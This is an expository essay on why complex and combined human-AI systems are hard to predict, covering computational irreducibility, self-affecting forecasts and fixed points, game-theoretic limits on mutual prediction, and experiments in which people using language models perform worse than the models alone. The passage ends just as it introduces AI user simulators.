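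In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most complex processes have no shortcut for computing their outcome, a property he called *computational irreducibility*. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) defines this property precisely. A process is irreducible if every program that computes its nth state, for every n, must compute something close to each earlier state along the way. "Close" means that a short extra computation can recover the earlier state from the program's working data. If T(n) is the time the best step-by-step simulation needs to reach state n, the simulation's average time per step is T(n)/n, and the extra computation must take a fraction of that time that approaches zero as n grows.

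From this definition they prove that no program can beat the simulation by more than a constant factor. If another program takes time M(n), there is a fixed number c such that, for all large n,

T(n) ≤ c × M(n)

This is because the extra computations take little time. Adding them to the other program turns it into a step-by-step simulation that is almost as fast, and no such simulation is substantially faster than the best one. Zwirn and Delahaye left open whether any particular process meets their definition. Their candidates included rule 30, the sequence of prime numbers and the chaotic rule 4x(1 − x).

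The theorem rules out a shortcut, but a forecaster who knows the starting state can still run the same steps on a faster computer or begin earlier. The theorem also ignores constant factors, which matter a great deal in practice. A simulation that runs 100 times faster than the real process covers a year in less than four days. Tabatabaei Ghomi adds that the definition compares how computing times grow, which determines only which program is faster in the long run. In an example about counting dividing bacteria, a method whose work doubles with every generation is faster than one whose work grows more slowly until the tenth generation.

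Irreducibility also concerns exact states. Wolfram reports that 500,025,038 of the first billion cells in rule 30's central column are black. A guess of one half would have missed that share by less than 0.003 percentage points, but it would not have helped predict the color of any single cell.

Other writers base their case for unpredictability on *NP-hardness*. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in a large family that includes many scheduling and routing puzzles, and nobody knows a fast general method for any of the hardest problems in that family. One NP-hard problem is finding the shortest round trip through a set of towns. Decades ago, specialised programs found exact solutions for sets of far more than 100 towns. Tabatabaei Ghomi cites an estimate that a computer using every atom in the universe would need 10⁶² centuries to solve the problem for 100 towns, but that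 is roughly the time it would take to try every route. People also often find good approximate answers to NP-hard problems, for instance when they seat guests at a wedding.

No one knows whether a fast general method exists for NP-complete problems (the P versus NP question), so an argument from NP-hardness depends on an unproved conjecture. The undecidability of the halting problem, Rice's theorem, and Zwirn and Delahaye's theorem are proved without that conjecture.

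### Schelling's neighbourhoods

The economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is an example of prediction without a formula. Two groups of people live scattered over a grid. In the version Lohse describes, people move when more than 70% of their neighbours belong to the other group.

In this model, someone with eight neighbours stays when five of them belong to the other group and moves only when six or more do. If two equally large groups are mixed at random, only about one person in seven initially wants to move. But each move changes the mix around both the old home and the new one, which may lead others to move. The model consistently ends in large, uniform neighbourhoods that few would have expected from such mild preferences. Lohse quotes Schelling's remark that there is "no simple correspondence of individual incentive to collective results".

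A forecaster can predict segregation without deriving it from a formula or knowing where anyone lives, because simulations from many random starts keep producing it. It is harder to predict which group will live on which streets, because that depends on the starting positions and the order of the moves.

Whether this counts as prediction is disputed. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls a large-scale feature of a system *weakly emergent* if simulation is the only way to derive it from the system's rules and outside conditions. Its main example is the Game of Life, a cellular automaton on a two-dimensional grid. No algorithm can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. One five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, settles down after 1,103 steps, but the only known way to find this out was to run it.

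Bedau accepts that a simulation with complete information can, in principle, predict such features with certainty. But it must go through every step, and he writes that some people would refuse to call this prediction. Lohse reports that Bedau later described these cases as irreducible in practice as a matter of principle.

Lohse answers that a computer can run through the steps faster than they happen in reality and deliver the result before the real event. If this isn't prediction, then neither is much of what scientists call prediction, including most forecasts from *agent-based models*, which simulate many interacting individuals. He adds that the simulation isn't mysterious, since we understand how the individual moves produce the pattern.

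Lohse's argument is stronger. A city council that learns in January what its neighbourhoods will look like in December has a forecast, however the computer produced it. But his example assumes a real neighbourhood that resembles the model "in all relevant respects", and most of the work of making such a forecast is finding out whether one does.

Bedau also points out that simulating a system open to outside influences requires all of those influences as inputs, in advance, which is a more serious problem for combined systems. Schelling's grid is closed, but a real town has new employers, changing rents and people who arrive from elsewhere. A faster computer would not supply that information.

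Simulation can still give probabilities without giving certainty. Bedau describes running the Game of Life from many random starts and counting how often a *glider*, a small pattern that travels across the grid, soon appears. The count gives a reliable probability for random starts in general, though finding out whether a glider will soon appear from a particular start usually requires running it.

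### Leaving out the detail

Physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following its molecules. They do this by *coarse-graining*, which means describing a system by a few summary quantities and ignoring the rest of the detail. It works when today's summary quantities are enough to predict tomorrow's.

In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld searched the 256 simple automata for such summaries. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, replaced each block with a single cell, and looked for a rule for the new cells. They accepted a rule only if, from every starting row, running the original automaton and then summarising gave exactly the same result as summarising first and then running the new rule.

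They succeeded with 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for example, looks random at the level of single cells. But if each block of three neighbouring cells is replaced by one cell, black only if all three were, the new cells follow a very simple rule under which black regions shrink steadily from the edges. Rule 184 is a crude model of one-lane traffic, in which a car moves forward whenever the space ahead is free. Grouping its cells in pairs turns it into a model of empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

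The most important cases are *universal* automata, which can carry out any computation and are therefore subject to the halting problem. Israeli and Goldenfeld call such undecidable systems irreducible, using the word more loosely than Zwirn and Delahaye do. One of these automata, rule 110, has a predictable summary that is nearly worthless. It records only whether certain sequences of cells are present, and because those sequences can never arise after the start, it soon records none anywhere. A universal automaton with 14 cell states, designed by Albert and Culik, is a better example. For one version of it, Israeli and Goldenfeld found a four-state summary that tracks three kinds of lasting structure. This summary never changes, even though complicated activity continues in the automaton itself.

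So a system can be unpredictable in detail and predictable in outline. The physicist Sornette (2008), in *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems*, believes the same holds for every natural and social science with empirical foundations, but the automata don't establish this. Their cells are all alike, obey one unchanging rule and respond only to their neighbours, whereas people differ and change their habits, and a single AI model can influence millions of them at once.

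A useful summary may also not exist for the quantity we want to predict. A forecaster can predict an AI assistant's market share from its present share alone only if assistants with the same share today tend to have similar shares next year. If one assistant's users are loyal employees of large firms and another's are students on a free trial, present share leaves out something that matters. The forecaster can add the type of user, and perhaps the length of contracts, but no theorem guarantees that the list will stay short.

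Even among the automata, Israeli and Goldenfeld found no summary for 16 rules, including rule 30. They suspect they lacked the computing power, and their numerical experiments suggest that almost every automaton has some summary at a large enough scale. But some of those summaries are as uninformative as rule 110's.

### Running the machine again

Unlike the people in a combined system, a language model is a fixed set of numbers and a procedure for using them, so its owner can simulate it by running a copy on the same input. With the same random numbers, the copy will give the same reply, apart from rounding differences that occasionally change a word. If the owner varies the random numbers and the model recommends a particular route in 300 of 1,000 runs, its true rate of recommending that route for that question is probably between 27% and 33%.

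The halting problem doesn't stop a model's owner from testing in advance how it will reply, because replies have a maximum length. Irreducibility doesn't either, because the owner can run the model instead of looking for a shortcut. Many copies can run at once and finish before the first customer asks the question. Predicting the replies is harder for an outsider without access to the model. If the model searches the web or remembers earlier conversations, the owner must reproduce that material too, and the test is out of date once a new version replaces the model.

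Nobody can do the same with a person. Someone who answers a question a second time remembers the first, and researchers can't restore the earlier state of mind or run a year of someone's life in an afternoon. Lohse accepts that researchers have no direct access to people's mental states, so they can't simply copy the starting state into a simulation.

The model's later replies are also hard to predict, because they depend on what the user types. If a user might plausibly respond in ten ways at each turn, five turns allow 100,000 different conversations. The model's owner could run it on every one of them and still not know which one will take place, because the owner doesn't know what users already believe, what they will ask or how they will react to the answers.

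When the aim is to predict totals, testing other people can partly make up for being unable to re-run the same person. A company can't show the same customer two versions of an assistant for the first time, but it can show one version to 1,000 customers and the other to 1,000 similar ones. The averages may then predict what the next 100,000 will do, if they resemble the people in the test and don't influence one another much. Researchers also use language models as stand-ins for people. These can be re-run, but it's unclear how closely they match the people they replace. When an AI system affects a whole country at once, there is no second group to compare, and the country goes through the change only once.

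## Predictions that change the behaviour they predict

People can read a forecast and change their plans, whereas a cellular automaton runs the same way whatever anyone forecasts about it. When a navigation app warns of a jam on the motorway, some drivers go another way, and the jam may never form. A *performative prediction* changes the outcome it predicts once people know it or act on it. If people's reactions made every public forecast of human behaviour wrong, better data and computers could not make one correct.

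### Morgenstern's objection

The economist Oskar Morgenstern came close to that conclusion in *Wirtschaftsprognose*, his 1928 book on economic forecasting. Leonard (2010), in *Von Neumann, Morgenstern, and the Creation of Game Theory*, finds three arguments in it: economic data came in samples too small and too varied for statistical methods, the processes behind the business cycle followed only loose laws, and consumers would react to any forecast in ways that made it false.

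Better data and theory could weaken the first two arguments, but the third would apply even to a forecaster who knew everything about the economy as it stood. In *Fortune Tellers*, Friedman (2014) quotes Morgenstern's claim that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure".

Morgenstern compared the situation to Sherlock Holmes and Professor Moriarty each trying to guess what the other will do. If Holmes plans to take the train to Dover, Moriarty will go there to catch him, so Holmes should get off earlier, but Moriarty can foresee that too. Morgenstern called this an "insoluble paradox" and thought it got worse with more than two people.

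A forecast can be correct even if people react to it, because a forecaster who knows how they will react can allow for the reaction before publishing.

### A forecast that allows for its own effect

Suppose a traffic service announces each morning what share of drivers will take route A instead of route B. Without an announcement, 80% would take A. Drivers dislike crowds, so the higher the published forecast p, the fewer of them choose A:

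share taking A = 0.8 − 0.6p

If the service publishes 0.8, its estimate of what drivers would have done anyway, only 0.32 of them take A. Publishing the forecast has made it wrong, as Morgenstern warned. If the service instead publishes 0.5, the share taking A is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. The forecast is correct even though it led three drivers in ten to change their route. A published forecast that comes true after everyone has reacted to it is called a *fixed point*.

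Two papers from 1954 proved that fixed points exist under fairly general conditions. Herbert Simon wrote about election polls, and Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, about the market for a commodity whose suppliers read price forecasts. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, sums up their result. Let R(p) be the outcome that follows when the forecaster publishes p. If R is bounded and continuous, there is at least one forecast p* for which

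R(p*) = p*

*Continuous* means that a small enough change in the forecast causes only a small change in the outcome. For a single share between 0 and 1, the proof is short. The outcome can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 1, so the gap R(p) − p is at least zero when p is 0 and at most zero when p is 1. Because the gap changes continuously, it must equal zero for some p, and that forecast is correct. For several quantities, such as the shares on ten different roads, both papers used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

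In Simon's case, voters may move towards the party that leads in the polls (the *bandwagon effect*) or towards the one that trails (the *underdog effect*). Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues report in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that researchers disagree about how strong these effects are. Suppose a candidate would get 55% if there were no poll, and each point of published support above 50% gains the candidate another 0.2 points. If a pollster publishes 55%, the candidate will get 56%, so the pollster would have to publish 56.25% to be exactly right. If each point loses the candidate 0.2 points instead, the correct figure to publish is about 54.2%.

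Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in predicting social events is making a correct private prediction, one that nobody announces. Three decades later, Grunberg still held in *Predictability and Reflexivity* (1986) that in most cases where public forecasts are self-defeating, at least one correct forecast exists.

### What the forecaster has to know

The theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists but doesn't show how to find it. Palacio-Vera objects that the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction R, including how far people will believe the announcement. In the route example, suppose that only half the drivers pay attention to the forecast and that 80% of the others take A as usual. The share taking A is then 0.8 − 0.3p. If the forecaster publishes 0.5, the actual share is now 0.65. The correct forecast is about 0.615.

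A service that doesn't know R can sometimes find the fixed point by publishing each day's result as the next day's forecast. With the original reaction and a first forecast of 0.8, the next forecasts are 0.32, 0.608, 0.435 and 0.539. They approach 0.5 because each miss is 60% as large as the one before. The same method can fail if drivers react more strongly. Suppose 0.5 is still the correct forecast, but each extra percentage point in the forecast turns away 1.5% of all drivers. A first forecast of 0.6 then leads to 0.35, 0.725 and 0.1625, and soon the forecast and the traffic swing between 0 and 1 without ever settling at 0.5.

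Whether a public forecast can be correct depends heavily on whether people want to do what others do. Palacio-Vera models two types of people, "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, as drivers avoiding a jam do, and "trackers", who do the same as they expect most others to do. People in the model also revise their expectations after each mistake. If enough of them are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people will believe it.

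Depositors in a bank run are trackers. If each withdraws only when most others seem likely to, either a forecast of a run or a forecast of no run can come true. Before any announcement, the outcome depends on what depositors happen to expect of one another, which an outsider may have no way of knowing. A forecaster whom everyone believes can announce either outcome and be right. A public forecast can therefore succeed where a private one would fail, but the forecaster is then choosing the outcome as well as predicting it.

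### When small changes have large effects

Critics of the 1954 proofs attacked the assumption of continuity. Simon returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In 1998 the cosmologist John Barrow objected that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices" (Barrow, in *In short*, a letter to Times Higher Education). A driver choosing between two routes, for example, has no intermediate option.

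This objection is weaker for large groups. With 10,000 drivers, the share taking route A can only be a multiple of 1/10,000. If the drivers otherwise respond smoothly, rounding to whole drivers changes the share by at most 0.005 percentage points, which is too little to matter in a traffic forecast. If each driver instead chooses at random, with a probability that varies smoothly with the forecast, the *expected* share is continuous even though each choice is discrete. At the fixed point of 0.5, the number of drivers on route A will usually be within 100 of 5,000.

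The objection is serious when everyone changes their mind at the same point. Suppose each driver avoids A if the forecast p exceeds a personal limit. If the limits are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share taking A is 1 − p, and a forecast of 0.5 is correct. If the limits are spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.55, 0.5 is still correct, but publishing 0.51 brings the share down to 0.4. If every limit is exactly 0.5, everyone takes A when p is at most 0.5 and nobody does otherwise, so no forecast is correct. A navigation app that chose every driver's route by one cut-off would have this effect.

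This last case has no fixed point. Any forecast of 0.5 or less sends all the drivers to A, and any higher forecast sends none there. The service will therefore be off by at least half of the drivers, whatever single number it publishes.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a model of a whole economy of traders facing uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 theorem therefore doesn't guarantee a correct public forecast for every market, though Jordan's result doesn't imply that such forecasts are rare.

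### Calibrated forecasts without a fixed point

A forecasting service may be right on average even if it can't be right every day. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved that calibrated forecasts, which match how often things happen, can always be found efficiently, even when people's reactions to the forecasts change abruptly.

The drivers with a common limit of 0.5 show how this can work. Each morning the service tosses a coin and publishes 0.500 for heads and 0.501 for tails. Everyone takes A on heads days, and nobody does on tails days. Over a year, the forecasts average about 0.5005 and the share of drivers on A averages about 0.5, so anyone who rounds both forecasts to 50% will find that drivers took A about 50% of the time.

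The average alone is a weak test, however. A service that published 1 and 0 on alternate days would also have the right average, and it would be as wrong as possible every single day. Perdomo therefore asks for more. Let x stand for what the forecaster knows about a person, p for the forecast and y for the outcome. A test c(x, p) is a rule for weighting the cases in the record, for instance by giving more weight to older drivers or to high forecasts. The forecasts pass if, for every test in a chosen collection,

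|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε

where E is the expected value and ε a small margin of error. The difference y − p must nearly average out under every one of these weightings. According to Perdomo, the 1954 papers considered only the simplest test, which weights all cases equally.

A service that alternates between 1 and 0 fails a test that gives more weight to high forecasts. The coin-tossing service passes every test whose weights change smoothly with the forecast p, because such a test gives 0.500 and 0.501 almost the same weight. It would fail a test that counted only the days when it forecast exactly 0.500.

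Perdomo's method needs no model of how people react. One algorithm he uses, K29, records its errors. Before each new forecast, it adds up its past errors for each possible value of p, giving more weight to cases that resemble the present one. It then publishes a value at which the weighted errors cancel out. If past outcomes were, on balance, higher than forecast for every value of p, it publishes 1, and if they were lower for every value, it publishes 0.

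Because the algorithm forecasts where it has no bias so far, a new error can't add to an existing one in the same direction. The total bias therefore grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of forecasts, and the average bias shrinks towards zero. This holds even against an opponent who sees each forecast before deciding the outcome. For future cases, Perdomo has the forecaster pick a past day at random and use that day's forecasting rule.

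The guarantee can require a lot of data. For 100 tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's formula limits the error, on a scale from 0 to 1, to about 0.21 after 10,000 forecasts and about 0.021 after a million. Actual errors may be much smaller.

The theorem also depends on three assumptions. First, outcomes must lie within known bounds, as shares and probabilities do. Second, the forecaster must be able to draw repeatedly from the same population, whose members keep reacting to a given forecast in the same way. This excludes one-off events, such as a country's first year with a new AI system. Third, forecasts can change outcomes but must not change the characteristics they are based on. A lender's forecasts break this assumption if applicants open extra accounts to improve their scores.

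Within those limits, allowing for jumps matters in practice. Perdomo gives the example of school counsellors who offer extra help to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold. For a student near the threshold, a tiny change in the forecast can determine whether they get help. Earlier methods for finding such forecasts mostly assumed that reactions were smooth.

But calibrated forecasts may be useless. The coin-tossing service publishes a forecast of about 0.5 every day, while the true share is always 0 or 1, so its forecasts explain none of the variance in the share.

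Perdomo proves the stronger point that a calibrated forecaster can do as badly as any forecaster could, even when the forecast has a much smaller effect on the event. Suppose an event's probability is p + 0.01 when the published forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 when it is higher, so that no single forecast is ever exactly right. A forecaster who switches at random between 0.5 and a number just above it passes all the smooth tests, but has an average squared error of about 0.25, the same as always forecasting 50% for a coin toss. If the forecaster had always published 0, the event would have happened only 1% of the time, and the average squared error would have been 0.01.

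Anyone checking the data afterwards would miss the problem. About half the events happened, so they would find that no other forecasting rule could have beaten 50%. Perdomo, following earlier work, calls such a forecaster *performatively stable*. But a different forecaster would have led to different events, which might have been much more predictable.

Forecasters who want a good score for accuracy have a reason to push events towards certainty. In Perdomo's example, publishing a probability of 1 earns the same score as publishing 0, though the difference would matter greatly to patients if the event were an illness.

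### A device that does the opposite

As a group, the drivers who all switch at 0.5 behave like a machine that philosophers have discussed since the 1960s. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, calls it a *counterpredictive device* and describes a box with a red light and a green light. The box, which a beginner could program, flashes red when given the prediction that it will flash green, and vice versa.

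The box is a problem for the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's 1814 claim that a vast enough intellect, knowing all the forces in nature and the position of everything in it, could calculate the entire future. If such an intellect has to tell the box what it predicts, the prediction will be wrong, even though the box is fully deterministic and the intellect has unlimited time and computing power.

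The box's behaviour depends on the prediction, so the predictor can't work out what the box will do without first knowing its own prediction. Each answer it reaches changes the calculation, and it has to start again. More data about the past wouldn't help, because the missing fact is the prediction itself.

This difficulty affects only predictions that are revealed to the device. An onlooker who sees the predictor enter "green" can write "red" on a slip of paper, without showing it to the device, and be right every time. Similarly, an observer who sees the traffic service publish 0.501 knows that nobody will take route A that day.

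A forecast may be hard to keep secret. In an earlier version of the puzzle, which Ismael credits to the philosopher Michael Scriven, the device isn't told the prediction. It has the same information as the predictor, simulates the predictor's calculation and does the opposite of the result, so the outcome depends on which of them calculates faster. Similarly, if anyone can download an AI forecaster, people can find out roughly what a withheld forecast was by running the same model on the same data.

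Ismael also denies that determinism implies a perfect predictor could exist inside the universe. To calculate an event exactly, a predictor would need to know about everything that could influence that event. According to relativity, some of those influences can't reach the predictor while there is still time to give a warning.

How much this matters depends on the subject. As Ismael notes, a forecast of the tides in New Zealand has practically no effect on them, whereas election forecasts can affect who votes, and investors act on one another's predictions. But few people behave like the box. Most voters who hear a forecast ignore it or shift a little, and such reactions can have fixed points.

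The total for a group of counterpredictive devices can be predictable. Suppose an operator has 10,000 of the boxes and tells 3,000 that they will flash green and 7,000 that they will flash red. All 10,000 predictions are false, but exactly 7,000 boxes will flash green. The operator can correctly announce that total beforehand, as long as each box responds only to the prediction about itself.

### Two players who predict each other

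Holmes and Moriarty are each trying to predict the other, which makes their problem different from the box. In 2001, Foster and Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that in some games like theirs, perfectly rational players never learn to predict each other.

Their example is the game of matching pennies, in which players A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails at the same moment every day. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. Holmes and Moriarty are playing a version of it, since Moriarty wants to get off at the same station as Holmes, and Holmes wants to get off at a different one.

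If the prize is always one dollar and both players know it, the game has one *Nash equilibrium*, a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only their own. In this equilibrium, each player randomly plays heads half the time. Neither can predict the other's next move, but both know the probabilities, and Foster and Young count this as good prediction.

They then replace the dollar with snacks. If both coins show heads, B buys A an ice cream cone, and if both show tails, B buys A a milk shake. If A plays heads and B plays tails, A buys B a coke, and if A plays tails and B plays heads, A buys B a bag of chips. Neither player knows how much the other likes each snack.

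If A notices a pattern and expects B to play tails tomorrow, A will certainly play tails too. But if B is also good at predicting, B will expect this and play heads, and A's prediction will be wrong. So if both are good predictors, at least one of them must choose at random.

A perfectly rational player chooses at random only when both moves seem exactly equally good. Suppose B values the four outcomes like this:

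| | A plays heads | A plays tails |
|---|---|---|
| **B plays heads** | B buys a cone: −2 | B eats chips: +2 |
| **B plays tails** | B drinks a coke: +3 | B buys a shake: −1 |

With these numbers, B's two moves are equally good only if B thinks A will play heads with probability exactly 0.375. If B's forecast is 0.376, tails is worth 0.504 and heads 0.496, so B will certainly play tails.

B forms this forecast from the moves so far, and on any given day only a finite number of histories are possible. B's tastes can take any value in a continuous range, so the chance that one of those forecasts exactly matches the point where B is indifferent is zero. The same is true of A. So on any given day, at least one of them is making a bad prediction.

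This argument works for players who think only about today's prize. Most of Foster and Young's proof deals with players who plan ahead, since they could follow more complicated strategies. Roughly, what one player wins the other loses, and each can about break even by tossing a coin. If both predicted well, neither could expect to gain much from the other, and to keep it that way both would have to play at random for many days in a row. That requires them to be exactly indifferent, which again has probability zero.

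The theorem covers two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to use all their moves at random. It also makes these assumptions:

- Before play starts, chance changes each payoff slightly. The players know how large the changes can be, but each sees only their own payoffs.
- The game goes on for ever, and both players are perfectly rational, though they may care less about later rounds.
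- They learn about each other only from the moves they observe.

If the random changes are small enough, it is certain for almost all payoffs that at least one player never learns to predict the other. Foster and Young say a player learns to predict if the average squared gap between the player's forecast probabilities and the opponent's actual probabilities shrinks to zero. Play also does not come close to a Nash equilibrium.

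An earlier theorem seems to point the other way. According to Foster and Young, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict one another if their initial beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives some probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is really using. The players update their beliefs after every move.

The two theorems are compatible because the grain of truth is hard to obtain in games like matching pennies, as the economist John Nachbar pointed out. Foster and Young give an example in which each player assumes that the other tosses a biased coin and tries to estimate the bias. For almost any estimate, the best reply is a definite move, heads on some days and tails on others. So neither player tosses a coin, and each gave zero probability to the strategy the other actually uses.

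Foster and Young stress that their result is about prediction by the players. An outside observer may still find regular averages. If each player assumes that the other will keep to the past frequencies of heads and tails, and chooses the best reply, then in games like matching pennies the long-run frequencies approach those of the equilibrium. With the tastes in the table, A would eventually play heads about 37.5% of the time. An observer keeping count could forecast next year's number of heads quite well, even while the players continued to mispredict each other from day to day.

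### A person and an AI that adapt to each other

People and AI systems are often not opponents. If a user and an assistant both want to agree on a meeting time, "we both choose Tuesday" is a stable solution, and the theorem doesn't cover games that have a solution like this. Foster and Young extend a weaker result to all finite games by allowing random changes of any size in the payoffs. Any game then has some chance of becoming something like matching pennies, but they show only that this chance is above zero. Spammers and a spam filter that learns from their messages are closer to the games the theorem covers, as are a fraudster and a bank's detection software.

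Even in these cases, neither side is perfectly rational. A person who values two moves at 0.504 and 0.496 will probably choose each some of the time. A language model usually draws its replies at random from a set of probabilities, so it doesn't always pick the best one either. The proof doesn't apply to players whose probabilities change smoothly with what they expect, because it assumes that players choose at random only when they are exactly indifferent. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out such players learning to predict each other, though it doesn't show that they will.

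An AI may also not adapt at all. Many models don't change between releases and remember nothing between conversations. A person who plays matching pennies against a program that always chooses heads with probability 0.6 can learn that probability by keeping count. The theorem applies better to systems that remember each user or that developers constantly retrain.

People and AI systems also have information beyond each other's past moves. Users can tell an assistant what they want, which players in the theorem can't do. A developer can run copies of the model to see how it will respond. An AI system may have records of thousands of similar users, so it has a good idea of a new user's tastes before the first move. This information helps least in contests, which the theorem describes best, because opponents have reasons to hide or misstate what they want.

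The company that runs the AI can often be an outside observer. A mail provider might find that its filter stops about the same share of spam each month, although neither the filter nor the spammers can predict what the other will do next. But if the provider uses that figure to decide when to retrain the filter, it influences the outcome it is predicting. The spammers will then face a different filter, and the earlier average may no longer hold.

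## Experiments with one person and one AI

One person working with one AI is the smallest combined system and the easiest to test. Researchers can measure how well the person and the AI each do a task alone and how well they do it together, then check whether the separate results predict the joint one. In several large experiments, the separate results did not predict it well, and the records of the conversations show fairly precisely where such forecasts go wrong.

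### Where the right diagnosis got lost

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested medical advice. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student suddenly getting a severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

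The researchers then asked 1,298 people in the UK to imagine having the symptoms, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered. Most participants had to consult one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high as theirs. If a third of the people using a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have.

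People using a model were worse at naming conditions than either people or the models alone. A forecaster might reasonably have expected a result between the two. That guess would have been less wrong for choosing a course of action, where the models alone chose correctly in 56.3% of cases and people did so in about 43%, with or without a model.

The transcripts show how the success rate fell in two steps:

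| Share of cases with a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the whole scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model in conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| User's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop came mainly from what users left out. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, and in 16 of them the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned further symptoms later. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains lasting an hour. The model suggested indigestion. The participant had left out details, such as where the pain was and how often it came, that would probably have led the model to suggest gallstones.

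Doctors deal with this problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that much of the difficulty arises before a patient asks the AI anything, because patients don't know which facts matter. In a classic study it cites, the diagnosis doctors made from the referral letter and the patient's history matched their final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new outpatients.

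The second drop happened after the model had named a relevant condition. At most about half of the users who saw a relevant condition included one in their final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions users listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so users did only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

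The models also made errors. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The separate tests did not measure how often users tell the model enough or how often they recognise a good suggestion. Formulas for joint accuracy can use these rates, but researchers can't obtain them by testing the model alone. Exam questions don't supply them either, because each question contains all the facts needed to answer it and nobody has to interpret the model's reply before the examiner marks it. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a widely used medical test, and found that the scores were largely uncorrelated with the results of the people who used the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions,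 but its users' success rate was below 20%.

### One question at a time

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) used ordinary multiple-choice questions rather than medical scenarios, which give untrained people unfamiliar problems. It measured how well people alone, AI alone and both together answered the same questions. The 396 questions covered mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and came from MMLU, a standard test of language models. Paid participants answered some questions alone and others after chatting with either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The resulting dataset contains 7,336 conversations.

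The AI's solo score was closer to the joint score when researchers tested the AI the way people actually use it. Across the ten combinations of model and subject, the AI's accuracy differed from the joint accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points when it had to reply with a single letter, as in many published tests, and by 10 points when it could answer freely, as it does for real users. About half of the original forecasting error therefore came from testing the AI unrealistically.

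A 10-point error still matters to anyone choosing between models. In the free-answer test, GPT-4o on its own was 25 points more accurate than Llama-3.1-8b. Its advantage was 9 points among people who went straight to the AI and 5 points among people who first tried each question alone. A company that bought GPT-4o because of its solo score would have greatly overestimated the benefit.

Forecasts for single questions were worse. The correlation between the AI's accuracy on a question and the joint accuracy was about 0.45. Some of the mismatch arose because a limited number of people answered each question, so the measured joint accuracy was imprecise. But Chang and colleagues calculated that if this were the only reason, the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94.

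They also fitted a linear model, which predicts the joint accuracy on a question from a weighted sum of the two separate accuracies:

joint accuracy = a + b × (people alone) + c × (AI alone)

The predictions had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual results when people tried the question first, and 0.63 when they went straight to the AI. Squaring these correlations shows that the predictions explained about 30% and 40% of the variance between questions. The separate scores therefore help predict which questions the pair will get right, but they leave more than half of the variance unexplained. A more flexible formula might do somewhat better with the same two scores.

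The conversations suggest that the formula didn't account for how people use a model in practice. Only 34% of them went the way a standard test assumes, with the user repeating the question almost exactly, the model answering, and the user submitting that answer. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o always got right alone. The model gave the right answer in only 36% of these, a wrong one in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. Often the user had asked a related but different question, for instance by leaving out a fact that a maths problem needed.

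Users also helped the AI on some questions, where the pair succeeded although the model almost always failed alone. In nearly half of these conversations, the model gave the right answer, which suggests that how the user asked had helped. In others, the user rejected a wrong answer.

With GPT-4o, working with a person lowered accuracy on 57% of questions and raised it on 15%. With Llama-3.1-8b, it lowered accuracy on 39% and raised it on 44%. This helps explain why Llama's average in mathematics hardly changed when people used it, even though its results on individual questions did. Errors in both directions partly cancelled, as they do among the 10,000 independent users, so a forecast of the average could be accurate even when forecasts for single questions were not.

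### AI models that play the user

If the missing information lies in the conversation, simulating the conversation might be a cheap way to get it. A *user simulator* is an AI model that plays a human user, so that developers can test an interaction without people.

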